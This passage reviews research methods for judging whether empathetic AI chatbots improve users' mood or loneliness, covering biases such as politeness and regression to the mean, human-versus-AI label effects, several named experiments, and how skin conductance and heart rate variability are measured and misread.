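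Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text-based experiment with 132 people. In the original, with about ten people per group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one. In the repeat it was 5.7 on both. Today's participants may no longer feel any need to be polite to a desktop computer. Heyselaar also suggests that they may have assumed the two machines were connected and been polite to both.

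The result may not apply to empathetic agents. The computer in these experiments never called itself "I" and showed no emotion, whereas an empathetic agent tells the user it is sorry to hear about her day. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to manage the impression they gave when they believed the interviewer was human rather than a computer. If an empathetic agent seems more human than a neutral one, its users may be more polite to it, and the comparison will favour empathy even if both groups feel the same. The risk is greatest when the agent itself asks "Do you feel better now?", because answering "no" sounds like a complaint.

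Researchers should ask the questions on a separate page, preferably on another device, without the agent's name or face, and tell participants that the agent will not see their answers. This should remove most politeness towards the agent, but not politeness towards the researchers who built it.

### Low moments, repeated questions and missing people

After an unusually bad score, a person's next score tends to be more ordinary. Suppose the average mood in a population is 60 on a 100-point scale, and a researcher recruits people at a low moment, when their average is 35. The correlation between two ratings by the same person is 0.6, and the scores are equally spread on both occasions. Without any treatment, the expected second score is:

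60 + 0.6 × (35 − 60) = 45

The group gains 10 points even though the agent has no effect. This is regression to the mean. Some of the recruits are usually unhappy, but others were having a bad day at the first rating, and many of them feel better by the second. The false gain is larger when the correlation between the two ratings is lower. Ratings ten minutes apart might have a correlation of 0.9, in which case the expected second score is 37.5 and the false gain is only 2.5 points. In the same study with a week between ratings, the false gain is much larger.

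A randomised control group lets researchers separate the effect of empathy from improvement that would have happened anyway. If both groups start with an average rating of 35 and the control group reaches 45 while the empathetic group reaches 48, the estimated effect of empathy is 3 points, although users of the empathetic agent improved by 13. Both groups must come from the same pool of recruits. If researchers compared people who opened a chatbot at a low moment with people recruited on an ordinary day, they would wrongly attribute the whole 10-point rebound to the chatbot. When a control group is impossible, researchers can average several ratings taken before the agent is introduced and use that as the starting point. This reduces the error but doesn't remove it if people signed up during a bad month.

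Asking people to rate their mood more than once can also change their ratings. A user who remembers answering 4 may choose 4 again to be consistent, or choose 5 because being asked again suggests that something should have changed. Rating her mood may also remind her of a worry she had put aside, which changes the feeling itself. A control group that answers the same questions cancels out effects that are the same in both groups, but the questions might still change how people respond to an empathetic agent. To check, researchers can skip the first rating for a randomly chosen half of each group, though this reduces precision. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first removes 36% of the variation in the second (0.6² = 0.36), so a study without first ratings needs about 56% more people for the same precision.

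Random assignment protects a study from bias much less when participants drop out. If 100 people use an agent for a month, and 80 improve by 5 points while 20 get worse by 20, the average change is zero. But if those 20 quit and skip the final questionnaire, the researcher sees an average gain of 5. Comparing each person's final score with their first doesn't help, because the people who got worse have no final score. A control group doesn't solve the problem either if people leave the two groups for different reasons, for example if unhappy users leave the neutral agent because they find it useless, while others leave the empathetic one because they find it intrusive.

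The best remedy for dropout is to keep asking people how they feel after they stop using the agent, and to analyze everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. Paying participants for completing questionnaires rather than for using the agent makes follow-up easier. Some will still stop responding, and no calculation can recover their answers. Researchers can only report how many people left each group and show how the result would change if those who left had done badly.

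### The same words from a person or a machine

Users' beliefs about AI can also affect their ratings. An enthusiast may expect a chatbot to cheer her up, while a sceptic may dismiss even its best replies. Novelty can also raise expectations for a time. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likeable with each conversation. Researchers can ask people beforehand how much they expect to benefit, and can describe both agents in the same way so that expectations start out similar. But expectations may diverge as soon as one agent turns out to be warm.

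Researchers can measure the effect of belief on its own by showing people the same kind of reply and changing only its stated source. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies that did this, with 6,282 participants. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds. The researchers told some of them that an AI was generating a reply and others that another participant was writing one, but an AI wrote every reply. Across the nine studies, people rated replies labeled as human as more empathic and supportive, and those replies produced more positive and fewer negative emotions. People who suspected that an AI had helped with a "human" reply rated it as less empathic.

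Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with a different language model. The label's effect on perceived empathy was d = 0.47, compared with 0.34 in the original. An effect of 0.34 means that the average person who thought the author was human gave a higher rating than about 63% of those who thought it was an AI. The effect on shared warmth, energy and trust was 0.37, compared with 0.43. Zhao's analysis included 272 of 348 recruits, and most of the others had failed an attention check. Excluding people after assignment carries the same risk as dropout, although the groups here remained similar in size, at 140 and 132.

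The effect is slightly smaller for medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI or a human working with an AI. They rated advice labelled as human more empathic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) than advice labelled as AI. Saying that a human had worked with the AI made no difference to either rating. The labels didn't affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

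Other experiments varied the real author as well as the label. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin and colleagues asked participants to describe a difficult situation, then gave them a reply from a person or an AI, with a label that was sometimes false. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were accurate.

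Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between a human reply and an AI reply, and always told them truthfully which they were getting. People chose humans more often, yet rated the AI's replies as better and felt more heard when they received them. In the first study the human replies came from five undergraduates, whom an AI might easily outperform, but the third study used selected high-quality replies, some from trained crisis responders. Because participants chose the source, they may have picked the AI when they were already well disposed towards it. The finding still shows that people can rate a reply highly even when they know it came from an AI.

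The effect of the label could be a bias or part of the real effect. It would be a bias if people felt the same after reading both replies but rated the one labelled as AI lower because they thought machines should not get credit for empathy. The question "How empathic was this reply?" encourages this because it asks people to judge the author as much as to report a feeling. Someone who believes that machines cannot care could reasonably give an AI a lower score while feeling just as comforted.

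Several findings suggest that the label does more than trigger a general habit of marking down AI. Rubin and colleagues' participants also reported feeling different emotions depending on the label. Being told that another person spent a minute thinking about your problem is a plausible reason to feel better, whatever the words. A general habit should also have lowered every rating, yet in Zhao's replication the effect was clear for sharing and caring and small and not statistically significant for understanding. In the medical experiment, the label left comprehensibility ratings unchanged. Still, selective ratings could also come from people applying their beliefs about what machines can and cannot do. Reported emotions are subject to demand characteristics too, although each participant in Rubin and colleagues' first study saw only one label, which made the comparison harder to guess.

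Corneille and Lush argue that expectations can produce genuine experiences. A patient who reports less pain after taking a sugar pill may really be in less pain, even though the sugar did nothing. Similarly, the label's effect on the user's mood may be real, even though the reply's wording didn't cause it.

For someone who wants to know whether empathetic replies help users of an AI agent, the relevant comparison keeps the label constant:

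E[Y(empathetic reply, AI label) − Y(neutral reply, AI label)]

As before, Y is the user's mood rating. Chatbot users normally know they are talking to a machine, so the estimate should reflect any loss caused by the AI label. An experiment that presents an AI's replies as human would probably overstate how much an openly artificial agent comforts its users. It could also misjudge the benefit of empathy over neutrality, because the label seems to matter most for replies that express shared feeling and care. For example, the label may weaken "I feel your pain" more than a reply that shows an understanding of the problem.

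## What people report after a single conversation

The experiments below asked people how they felt, or what they thought of the agent, within minutes of a conversation. They differ most in what the comparison group got: a neutral agent, a questionnaire, YouTube, a stranger to talk to, or nothing.

### Frustrated, anxious and excluded users

In an early experiment, published in 2002, Klein, Moon and Picard deliberately frustrated people playing a computer game. They tested three text-based programs: one responded with empathy, one only let players vent, and one ignored their feelings. *Practical Approaches to Comforting Users with Relational Agents* (Bickmore and Schulman, 2007) reports that the empathetic program reduced frustration significantly more than the other two. But the venting program gave no feedback, so its users may have felt ignored too.

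Bickmore and Schulman therefore compared empathy with a neutral acknowledgement. They gave 16 people, nearly all students, arithmetic problems with slightly too little time to solve them, and played an irritating sound after each mistake. A life-sized animated woman called Louise then asked how they felt. Everyone experienced two versions of this conversation. In one, they chose an answer such as "stressed" or "great" from a menu, and Louise responded with fitting sympathy or pleasure. In the other, they could say whatever they liked, but she always replied, "Really? That is interesting to hear."

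Compared with before the arithmetic, the positive score on the PANAS was 2.5 points lower after the empathetic version and 4.9 points lower after the neutral version. The difference between versions was statistically significant, with an effect size of about 0.56 relative to the spread of individual differences. The negative score was 2.9 points higher after both versions, so people were just as distressed after the empathetic one. Users were more satisfied with the empathetic Louise but did not like her significantly more. Only two of the eight outcomes showed a significant benefit, and with eight tests it is fairly likely that at least one will look significant by chance.

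De Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas (2020), in *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion*, studied a larger sample and a more social kind of distress. In their experiment, 128 people wrote a profile for what looked like a social network. Each participant's profile received one "like", while the others received about four on average. Participants' positive feelings fell and their negative feelings rose. Half of them then discussed the experience with Rose, an animated, talking chatbot that said things like "I'm sorry that this happened to you." The other half answered the same questions in an online form that replied with messages such as "Thank you for your feedback."

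Rose's users then rated their mood at an average of 3.77 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.45 for the others. The effect size was d = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.72, so the true benefit could be close to zero or fairly large. Both averages were slightly below the neutral midpoint of 4.

The groups differed in more than sympathy. Rose also had a face and a voice and made small talk. When people thought the others had disliked their profile, she said the others had probably been distracted, which is reappraisal as much as sympathy. She told those who had felt bad about themselves that she hoped the conversation would lift their spirits, which strongly hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. De Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that they varied both empathy and the presence of a chatbot, and expect that a neutral chatbot would have produced a smaller difference.

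### A chatbot, a stranger or YouTube

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, ran much larger experiments, but on loneliness rather than mood. A person can feel less alone and still be sad. The 2026 journal version includes an analysis of app reviews and four experiments.

App Store reviews provide only weak evidence. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of reviews of Replika, a companion app, but in only 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.73 stars, compared with 3.96 for the rest. Lonely people may rate apps more generously, and users who became lonelier may have stopped using the app without reviewing it.

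In the first experiment, people recruited online spent 15 minutes on one of five activities. They rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale, using statements such as "I feel left out." The last column shows each group's change as a standardised effect size.

| Activity | People | Before | After | Change | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 | 0.25 |
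| Chatting with a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 | 0.30 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 | 0.24 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 | 0.11 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 | 0.15 |

Every change except YouTube's was statistically significant. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that a chatbot relieves loneliness about as well as a person does, and better than YouTube. However, these tests measure change within each group, and a significant change in one group but not in another doesn't show that the two groups differ.

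In a rough comparison based on the published figures, loneliness fell by 3.7 points more with the chatbot than with YouTube (95% confidence interval about −1 to 8). The chatbot's advantage over talking to a stranger could be anywhere from −7 to 6 points. Both ranges are wide and include zero, so the experiment was too small to show that a chatbot reduces loneliness more than YouTube does, or as much as a stranger does. It does show a clear advantage of about 12 points over doing nothing, though roughly two fifths of that gap arose because people who sat alone without a device became lonelier.

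The result for people who believed the chatbot was human is even harder to interpret. Only 37% of those told they would talk to a person believed it, and the researchers excluded the rest. The believers may have been the people whose conversations went best. The researchers also moved participants into this group if no human partner appeared within a minute, so assignment was not fully random.

This experiment also wasn't designed to test empathy. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, and its instructions described it as "creative, interesting, very talkative" but did not tell it to respond to feelings. Users may have benefited from the lively conversation rather than from empathy.

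Participants also predicted how they would feel. On a separate score combining loneliness and lack of connection, chatbot users expected 43.6 points but reported 34.5 afterwards, so they underestimated the benefit. YouTube users underestimated it by almost as much, expecting 45.1 and reporting 36.8, which suggests that people's low expectations may have had little to do with AI.

### Relief that fades by the next day

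In a second experiment, 314 people completed seven daily 15-minute conversations with a caring chatbot based on GPT-4, while 362 others only rated their loneliness each day. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it (d = 0.20). The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant afterward. After their conversations, chatbot users were also less lonely than the control group. This difference was statistically significant on four of the seven days.

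The relief did not accumulate over the week. Loneliness declined slowly in both groups, and no faster among chatbot users. Seven drops of 5.9 points would have added up to 41, more than people's average loneliness at the start of a session. The journal abstract describes the reductions as "momentary".

A third group of 246 people predicted the effect of each conversation without having any. They expected an average drop of 4.4 points, but the actual drop was 5.9. This difference was significant when the researchers treated each daily rating as if it came from a different person, but not when they accounted for repeated ratings from the same person (p = 0.17). The evidence that people underestimate chatbots is therefore weaker here than in the first experiment.

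A randomised trial with 296 new university students also found short-term relief. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that the students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot group reported less negative mood after chatting than the journaling group did after writing, but their loneliness had not fallen by the end of the two weeks. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, texting a student produced a similar immediate drop in negative mood. Writing one sentence takes very little time, so the chatbot's advantage over journaling may come partly from having something to do.

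### Does feeling heard explain the benefit?

De Freitas and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of empathy in an experiment with 1,381 people and three chatbots based on GPT-4. One was a caring companion called Jessie, another was an assistant instructed to be formal, precise and impersonal, and the third could only convert units, do simple arithmetic and help with grammar. After 15 minutes, loneliness had fallen by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and had risen by 0.5 with the limited chatbot.

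Jessie's advantage over the assistant was therefore 6.6 points. The working paper reports this as d = 0.38, which is the advantage divided by the spread of people's changes in loneliness. Dividing by the spread of the loneliness scores themselves, about 29 points, gives an effect of about 0.23. That is close to the average shift of 0.21 that Coles and colleagues found when researchers told participants what to expect. Nobody told Jessie's users the hypothesis, but they could easily have guessed it.

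Participants also rated how far they felt heard, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes." Jessie scored 70.6 out of 100, the assistant 24.9 and the limited chatbot 11.5. To test whether this explained the reduction in loneliness, the researchers used a mediation analysis, which multiplies two quantities:

indirect effect = difference in feeling heard × extra relief per point of feeling heard

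Jessie scored 45.8 points higher than the assistant on feeling heard. The reported indirect effect on relief through feeling heard was 6.08 points, which implies that each extra point of feeling heard went with about 0.133 points of extra relief (6.08 ÷ 45.8). On this analysis, feeling heard accounts for about nine tenths of Jessie's 6.6-point advantage in relief.

The researchers ran the same calculation for how competently the chatbot handled the conversation. The working paper reports an indirect effect of 2.70 points for Jessie compared with the assistant and 1.16 compared with the limited chatbot. These figures appear to be swapped, because Jessie's lead in competence was much smaller over the assistant (13 points) than over the limited chatbot (31 points). If so, competence explains even less of Jessie's advantage over the assistant, which strengthens the case that feeling heard contributes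 to it.

However, only the first quantity in the multiplication comes from random assignment, because the researchers could randomly decide who talked to Jessie but not who felt heard. The 0.133 is a correlation between two sets of ratings that the same people gave at about the same time. Someone who enjoyed the conversation because Jessie was funny might report less loneliness and also give her a high score for understanding. A person who tends to answer generously would do the same. Feeling less lonely could also make someone remember the chatbot as a better listener.

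Even a weak correlation of this kind could produce nearly the whole effect. If people who felt 10 points more heard reported only 1.3 points more relief, for whatever reason, multiplying that by the huge difference in how heard people felt with the two chatbots would be enough. The analysis would therefore look much the same whether the cause was feeling heard or Jessie's liveliness. The chatbots differed in other ways too. Users saw "Jessie is writing" while Jessie replied, whereas the assistant's users saw "Processing your request, please wait" and a label on each message saying that an AI system had generated it.

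De Freitas and colleagues asked another 713 people about loneliness only after the conversation, so an earlier rating couldn't have prompted them to report an improvement. Jessie's users scored 25.6 for loneliness and the limited chatbot's users 36.9 (d = 0.40). According to Sasin's seminar report *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a chatbot also reduced loneliness more than journaling or YouTube did. Journaling lets people express themselves and YouTube distracts them, so neither expression nor distraction alone is likely to explain the benefit. But the chatbot offered company and novelty as well as attention, and any of these could have contributed.

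A more direct test would keep the chatbot equally warm and lively for everyone and vary only whether its replies showed an understanding of what the user had said. If loneliness fell more with the replies that did, the case that feeling heard reduces loneliness would be much stronger.

### When the user is already happy, sad or angry

Empathy might work differently depending on how someone feels at the start. To test this in *Are You Feeling Happy?*, Liao and Yan (2022) first asked students to describe the best thing that had happened to them that week, the worst thing, or their latest chore. The students then discussed their semester with a supposed chatbot that the researchers were secretly operating. One version said things like "I am sorry to hear that", and the other said "Got it."

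The empathetic version scored 3.80 out of 5 for satisfaction and the neutral one 2.94 (d ≈ 0.8). But the students' reported feelings afterwards showed no statistically significant difference between the two versions. Students who had recalled something good felt worse after the conversation than before, and those who had recalled something bad felt better. Liao and Yan suggest that chatbots may help people in a bad mood. A simpler explanation is that both moods were wearing off, which would have happened without a chatbot. Comparing these students with a group that recalled the same events and then waited could have shown which explanation was right.

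Students who had described a chore wrote slightly more positive messages to the empathetic chatbot than to the neutral one (0.28 compared with 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1). The other students showed no such difference, perhaps because they were preoccupied with their own feelings. But the study had only 26 students, with three to six in each of the six combinations of mood and chatbot, so a single unusual student could create or hide a difference.

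Anger may even cancel the advantage of an empathetic style. In *The Impact of Empathy in Conversational AI*, Brunswicker, Rashidian and colleagues (2024) asked 277 people to imagine a dispute with a landlord. Some read a version designed to make them angry, with capital letters and exclamation marks. All participants then used either a page of frequently asked questions or one of two legal chatbots. The chatbots followed the same logic, but one was impersonal and the other used phrases such as "we can solve this together".

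Among people who had not read the angry version of the story, empathetic wording raised the average trust score from 15.6 to 17.6, roughly half a standard deviation. Among those who had read it, the score was slightly lower with empathetic wording (15.2) than without it (15.7). Friendly phrases may irritate people who want their deposit back. The result needs to be replicated, partly because the article is inconsistent about which groups received which chatbot and which story.

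Brunswicker and colleagues also asked participants how angry they were at the end, but they report the answers only as a check that the story had made them angry. Comparing those answers between the two chatbots would have shown whether empathetic wording calmed participants down.

### Seeming kinder without a known effect on mood

With current language models, researchers can easily change how empathetic an agent seems while keeping almost everything else the same. Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer (2025), in *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance*, had 188 people discuss a difficult personal situation with GPT-4o-mini. For each message, the model wrote a reply and a very short "inner thought", such as "That makes me feel frustrated." Only half the participants saw these thoughts. The model had the same instructions in both groups, so its replies should have been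 equally supportive.

Displaying the thoughts, which were only a few words long, raised the median empathy rating from 64.5 to 74.0 out of 100. The effect is small (r = 0.17) because ratings varied widely within each group. This comparison is much cleaner than one between a caring companion and a formal assistant, but the researchers did not measure mood, so it is unknown whether the displayed thoughts made anyone feel better.

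Liao and Yan's experiment with students shows why that can't be assumed. So does Brun and colleagues' experiment with customer-service users, whose negative feelings fell equally with a warm chatbot and a stoic one. But both experiments, with 26 and 30 people, were too small to rule out a modest benefit. If the true effect on mood were the 0.37 that de Gennaro and colleagues found, an experiment would need about 230 people, split between two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

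### What the comparisons support

Taken together, the experiments give good evidence that people report feeling less lonely just after talking to a caring chatbot than after doing nothing or using a very limited one. There is also fairly good evidence of a smaller advantage over a formal assistant. For mood itself, the evidence that empathy adds something to an otherwise similar conversation is thin. Each experiment that measured feelings lacks a comparison that would help to separate empathy from the alternatives:

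| Experiment | Comparison used | Comparison missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bickmore and Schulman | Free speech with a stock reply | A neutral agent with the same menu |
| De Gennaro and colleagues | An online form | A neutral chatbot with the same face and voice |
| De Freitas and colleagues, first experiment | A person, YouTube or doing nothing | A neutral chatbot |
| De Freitas and colleagues, three chatbots | A formal assistant and a limited chatbot | An equally lively chatbot without empathy, and an ordinary friendly assistant |
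| Liao and Yan | The same script with neutral replies | The same mood exercise without a conversation |
| UBC Psychology | Another student or a one-sentence journal | A neutral chatbot used for the same length of time |

The most useful comparison in practice is between Jessie and an ordinary friendly assistant, because someone considering a companion app can already talk to a general-purpose chatbot that is fairly warm by default. If Jessie did better mainly because the other assistant was told to be impersonal, that person would gain little by switching.

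## What skin conductance and heart rate measure

Almost all the evidence on single conversations comes from self-reports. Skin conductance and heart rate are attractive additions because participants can't easily adjust them to please a researcher, and sensors can record them throughout a conversation without interrupting it. But many things besides emotion affect both signals, and several of them happen at once in a conversation.

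Skin conductance and heart rate both depend on the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as sweating and heartbeat without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch supports rest and recovery.

### From sweat glands to skin conductance

When sympathetic nerves activate the sweat glands, salty sweat rises in the ducts and the skin carries current more easily. Researchers usually measure this by attaching two electrodes to the fingers or palm, applying a small constant voltage and recording the current. Conductance is the current divided by the voltage, so a current of 2 microamperes at 0.5 volts gives a conductance of 4 microsiemens. *Publication recommendations for electrodermal measurements* (Boucsein, Fowles and colleagues) sets out standards for recording the skin's electrical activity.

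Skin conductance has a slow part and a fast part. The slow part, the skin conductance level, drifts over minutes. It often falls as a person sits quietly, so a fall during a conversation doesn't prove that the agent calmed the user. The fast part consists of skin conductance responses, which are brief rises on top of this level. They typically begin one to three seconds after an event, peak a few seconds later and then fade. If a user's conductance starts to rise half a second after the agent says "That sounds awful", the cause is probably something earlier, such as the user's own last sentence. Small responses also occur without any obvious cause, even at rest.

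Resting conductance varies greatly from person to person, so researchers often express each reading as a position within that person's own range:

corrected score = (SC − SCmin) / (SCmax − SCmin)

Suppose one user's conductance ranges from 2 to 6 microsiemens and another's from 8 to 20. Readings of 4 for the first and 14 for the second both give a corrected score of 0.5, because each is halfway through that user's range. Prendinger and Ishizuka's interview companion instead used the percentage change from rest, so a rise of 1 microsiemens counts as 50% for someone with a resting level of 2 but only 10% for someone with a resting level of 10.

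Range correction relies on two extreme readings, so a single false one can distort a user's scores. If a knock to an electrode produces a false maximum of 22 for the first user, her score for a reading of 4 drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The scores also depend on when researchers measure the extremes. If they take them from the conversation itself, a user who moves only between 4.0 and 4.2 microsiemens gets scores from 0 to 1, just like a user who moves between 4 and 8. This could hide a real difference in how strongly two agents arouse people. Measuring the extremes during separate tasks, such as quiet rest and a sudden loud noise, avoids this problem.

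Skin conductance rises with arousal because the sweat glands respond to sympathetic activity, which increases during both pleasant and unpleasant excitement. The parasympathetic branch has no comparable influence on them. In *Multimodal Assessment of Changes in Physiological Indicators when Presenting a Video Fragment* (2022), Kriklenko, Kovaleva and colleagues showed 18 young men a short horror clip on a monitor and in a virtual reality headset. Most found it intense, and many rated the experience as positive, but others did not. Skin conductance rose when they wore the headset, but that rise alone couldn't show who enjoyed the experience.

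### Two nerve supplies to the heart

The heart has its own pacemaker, a cluster of cells that would keep it beating without any signal from the brain. Sympathetic nerves speed this rhythm up, while parasympathetic fibres in the vagus nerve slow it down. Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues (2024), in *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies*, give the example of a typical 40-year-old at rest. Without either nerve supply, the heart would beat every 600 milliseconds. Sympathetic activity shortens the interval by 35 milliseconds and parasympathetic activity lengthens it by 280:

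600 − 35 + 280 = 845 milliseconds

An interval of 845 milliseconds between heartbeats corresponds to a heart rate of about 71 beats per minute (60,000 / 845). If this person's heart speeds up, sympathetic activity may have increased, parasympathetic activity may have decreased, or both. The two branches can also become more active together, and heart rate alone can't show which of these changes happened.

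The choice between beats per minute and the interval between beats also affects the result. Shortening the interval by 100 milliseconds raises heart rate by about 7 beats per minute if the interval was 1,000 milliseconds, but by 20 if it was 600. The same change in interval therefore looks like a stronger reaction in beats per minute when a user's heart already beats fast. Quigley and colleagues often prefer intervals because they change more nearly in proportion to parasympathetic activity.

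Standing up, moving and mental effort tend to raise heart rate. Close attention to something outside oneself, such as a picture or a voice, can slow the heart for a few seconds. A user who listens intently to a sympathetic reply might therefore have a slower heartbeat than one who ignores it, whether or not the reply comforts her.

*Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* nevertheless lists heart rate among the measures that vary with valence. Kriklenko and colleagues cite research in which unpleasant pictures slowed the heart much more than pleasant ones did. But looking at pictures requires little movement and no reply. In a conversation, a change of posture or a difficult question could easily hide such an effect.

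### Variation from beat to beat

Even at rest, the time between heartbeats keeps changing. A common measure of this variability is the root mean square of successive differences, or RMSSD:

RMSSD = √[sum of (next interval − current interval)² / number of differences]

If four intervals between heartbeats last 800, 820, 790 and 830 milliseconds, the successive differences are 20, −30 and 40. Their squares are 400, 900 and 1,600, which average about 967, and the square root of that average is about 31 milliseconds.

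RMSSD also depends on the order of the intervals. Rearranging them as 790, 800, 820 and 830 leaves their average and overall spread unchanged, but the successive differences are only 10, 20 and 10, and RMSSD falls to about 14 milliseconds. RMSSD therefore mainly measures quick changes. The parasympathetic nerves can change the heart's rhythm within a beat or so, while sympathetic effects begin after nearly two seconds and develop slowly. According to Quigley and colleagues, blocking the vagus nerve's effect on the heart eliminates RMSSD, which is why researchers use it as an index of parasympathetic activity.

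Four intervals can illustrate the formula but are too few to measure a person's RMSSD. Quigley and colleagues recommend about 30 seconds to a minute of data for measuring variation at normal breathing rates. Averaging several recordings as short as 10 seconds can also give a good estimate of resting RMSSD.

Many people interpret high heart rate variability as calm and low variability as stress. Gellisch and Burr (2025), in *Establishing a real-time biomarker-to-LLM interface*, fed live data from a chest strap to GPT-4, which then asked the wearer an easy question and a hard one. RMSSD was 52 milliseconds after the easy question and 26 after the hard one, which by the usual interpretation means stress rose.

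Their system also calculated the LF/HF ratio, which divides slow variation in the heartbeat by faster variation. People often treat a high ratio as a sign of stress, but here the ratio fell from 1.30 to 0.49 after the hard question, so the two supposed stress measures gave opposite results. Gellisch and Burr present the test as a demonstration rather than a validated stress experiment and acknowledge that the ratio is controversial. Quigley and colleagues advise against using it to measure sympathetic activity, because parasympathetic activity also affects the slow variation and activity in the two branches doesn't always change in opposite directions.

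The horror clip is another reason not to equate heart rate variability with calm. When the men watched it in the headset, their hearts beat faster, but their overall variability and the share of variation at breathing frequencies also rose. Kriklenko and colleagues interpret this as a stronger parasympathetic influence, but the headset is unlikely to have made a horror film relaxing. The men also breathed faster and less deeply, which makes their heart data harder to interpret.

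### Breathing, speaking and typing

The heart speeds up when a person breathes in and slows down when they breathe out. Within the normal range of about 7 to 24 breaths per minute, slower or deeper breathing makes these swings larger, even if average parasympathetic activity stays the same. If an agent tells a tense user to take slow, deep breaths, her heart rate variability will probably rise whether or not the advice calms her.

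Speaking disrupts this rhythm. A speaker inhales quickly and exhales slowly over a phrase, with pauses and bursts that depend on the sentence. Quigley and colleagues report that changing the balance between inhaling and exhaling may affect variability even when average breathing rate and depth do not explain the change. They therefore warn against comparing a silent baseline with a period of speech. A study that recorded users sitting quietly and then talking to an agent would mix the effect of the agent with the effect of talking.

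Comparing two agents doesn't fully control for the effect of speaking on heart rate variability. If users speak for six minutes out of ten with an empathetic agent and for three with a neutral one, their heart rate variability may differ for that reason alone. Random assignment can't remove the difference in speaking time because the agents cause it. Researchers can compare periods when users are listening silently, or ask users to talk about something unemotional beforehand and use that as the baseline.

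The timing of a conversation can also distort measurements of breathing-related variation in heart rate. Researchers often measure this variation between 0.12 and 0.40 cycles per second, or one cycle every 2.5 to 8.3 seconds. If a user and a voice assistant complete an exchange every 8 seconds, the heart's reactions to each turn will recur within that range, and an analysis program may count them as breathing-related variation.

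Researchers can record breathing with a chest belt and check whether it differed between the groups. They can also statistically adjust the heart data for breathing, but this may remove part of a real effect if the agent changed emotion and breathing together. Quigley and colleagues consider a result easiest to interpret when it appears both before and after the adjustment. Asking everyone to breathe at a fixed pace works in some laboratory tasks, but it takes effort and is impractical in a conversation.

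Some researchers recommend RMSSD because it seems less sensitive to breathing rate than some other measures. Quigley and colleagues are unconvinced. They think it may be less sensitive partly because it includes variation unrelated to breathing, which makes it a less specific measure of parasympathetic activity.

Typing avoids most of the breathing changes that speech causes. Still, people sometimes form words silently during difficult mental tasks, and this can disturb breathing too. A user struggling to describe a painful argument may also form words silently. Typing also moves the hands and wrists, where researchers often place their sensors.

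### Baselines, wrist sensors and missing beats

A baseline is useful only if it resembles the later measurement in everything except the agent. Users should sit in the same position and have time to settle, and the room should stay at the same temperature. Heat makes people sweat regardless of emotion, while cold narrows the blood vessels in the hands and changes the pulse signal. A user who stands during the baseline and sits during the conversation could appear calmer just because they sat down.

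How much a reading changes also depends on where it started. A user who has just climbed the stairs has more room to calm down than one who has been resting, and unusually high readings tend to fall even without an intervention. Researchers should therefore report each group's starting values as well as its average change.

Laboratory equipment usually detects heartbeats from electrical activity across the chest, which produces a sharp peak at each beat. A wrist sensor shines light into the skin and detects changes in blood flow. Its signal has rounder peaks, so the exact time of a beat is harder to identify. Blood vessels also alter the pulse on its way from the heart, so equal intervals between heartbeats can become unequal at the wrist. Wrist sensors often use green light, and skin colour affects green-light readings more than infrared ones.

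Quigley and colleagues report that light-based sensors usually agree well with chest recordings when people are at rest, but less well when they move. Timing errors affect RMSSD more than average heart rate, because RMSSD squares the differences between successive heartbeat intervals, so the errors don't cancel out. For skin conductance, the wrist is a weaker site than the palm because it has fewer sweat glands and typically reacts less to emotion.

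Missing a single heartbeat can badly distort an estimate of heart rate variability. If a sensor misses the beat between the intervals of 820 and 790 milliseconds in the earlier example, it records them as one interval of 1,610. The sequence becomes 800, 1,610 and 830, and RMSSD jumps from 31 to about 795 milliseconds. The error is smaller in a longer recording, but one missed beat in two minutes of data still raises RMSSD from a true value of 31 to about 100 milliseconds.

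Automatic cleaning can create the opposite error by removing the quick changes that RMSSD is supposed to measure. Gellisch and Burr's program suppresses isolated spikes by replacing each interval with the median of that interval and its two neighbours. If the first and last intervals stay unchanged, real intervals of 800, 820, 790 and 830 milliseconds become 800, 800, 820 and 830, and RMSSD falls from 31 to about 13 milliseconds.

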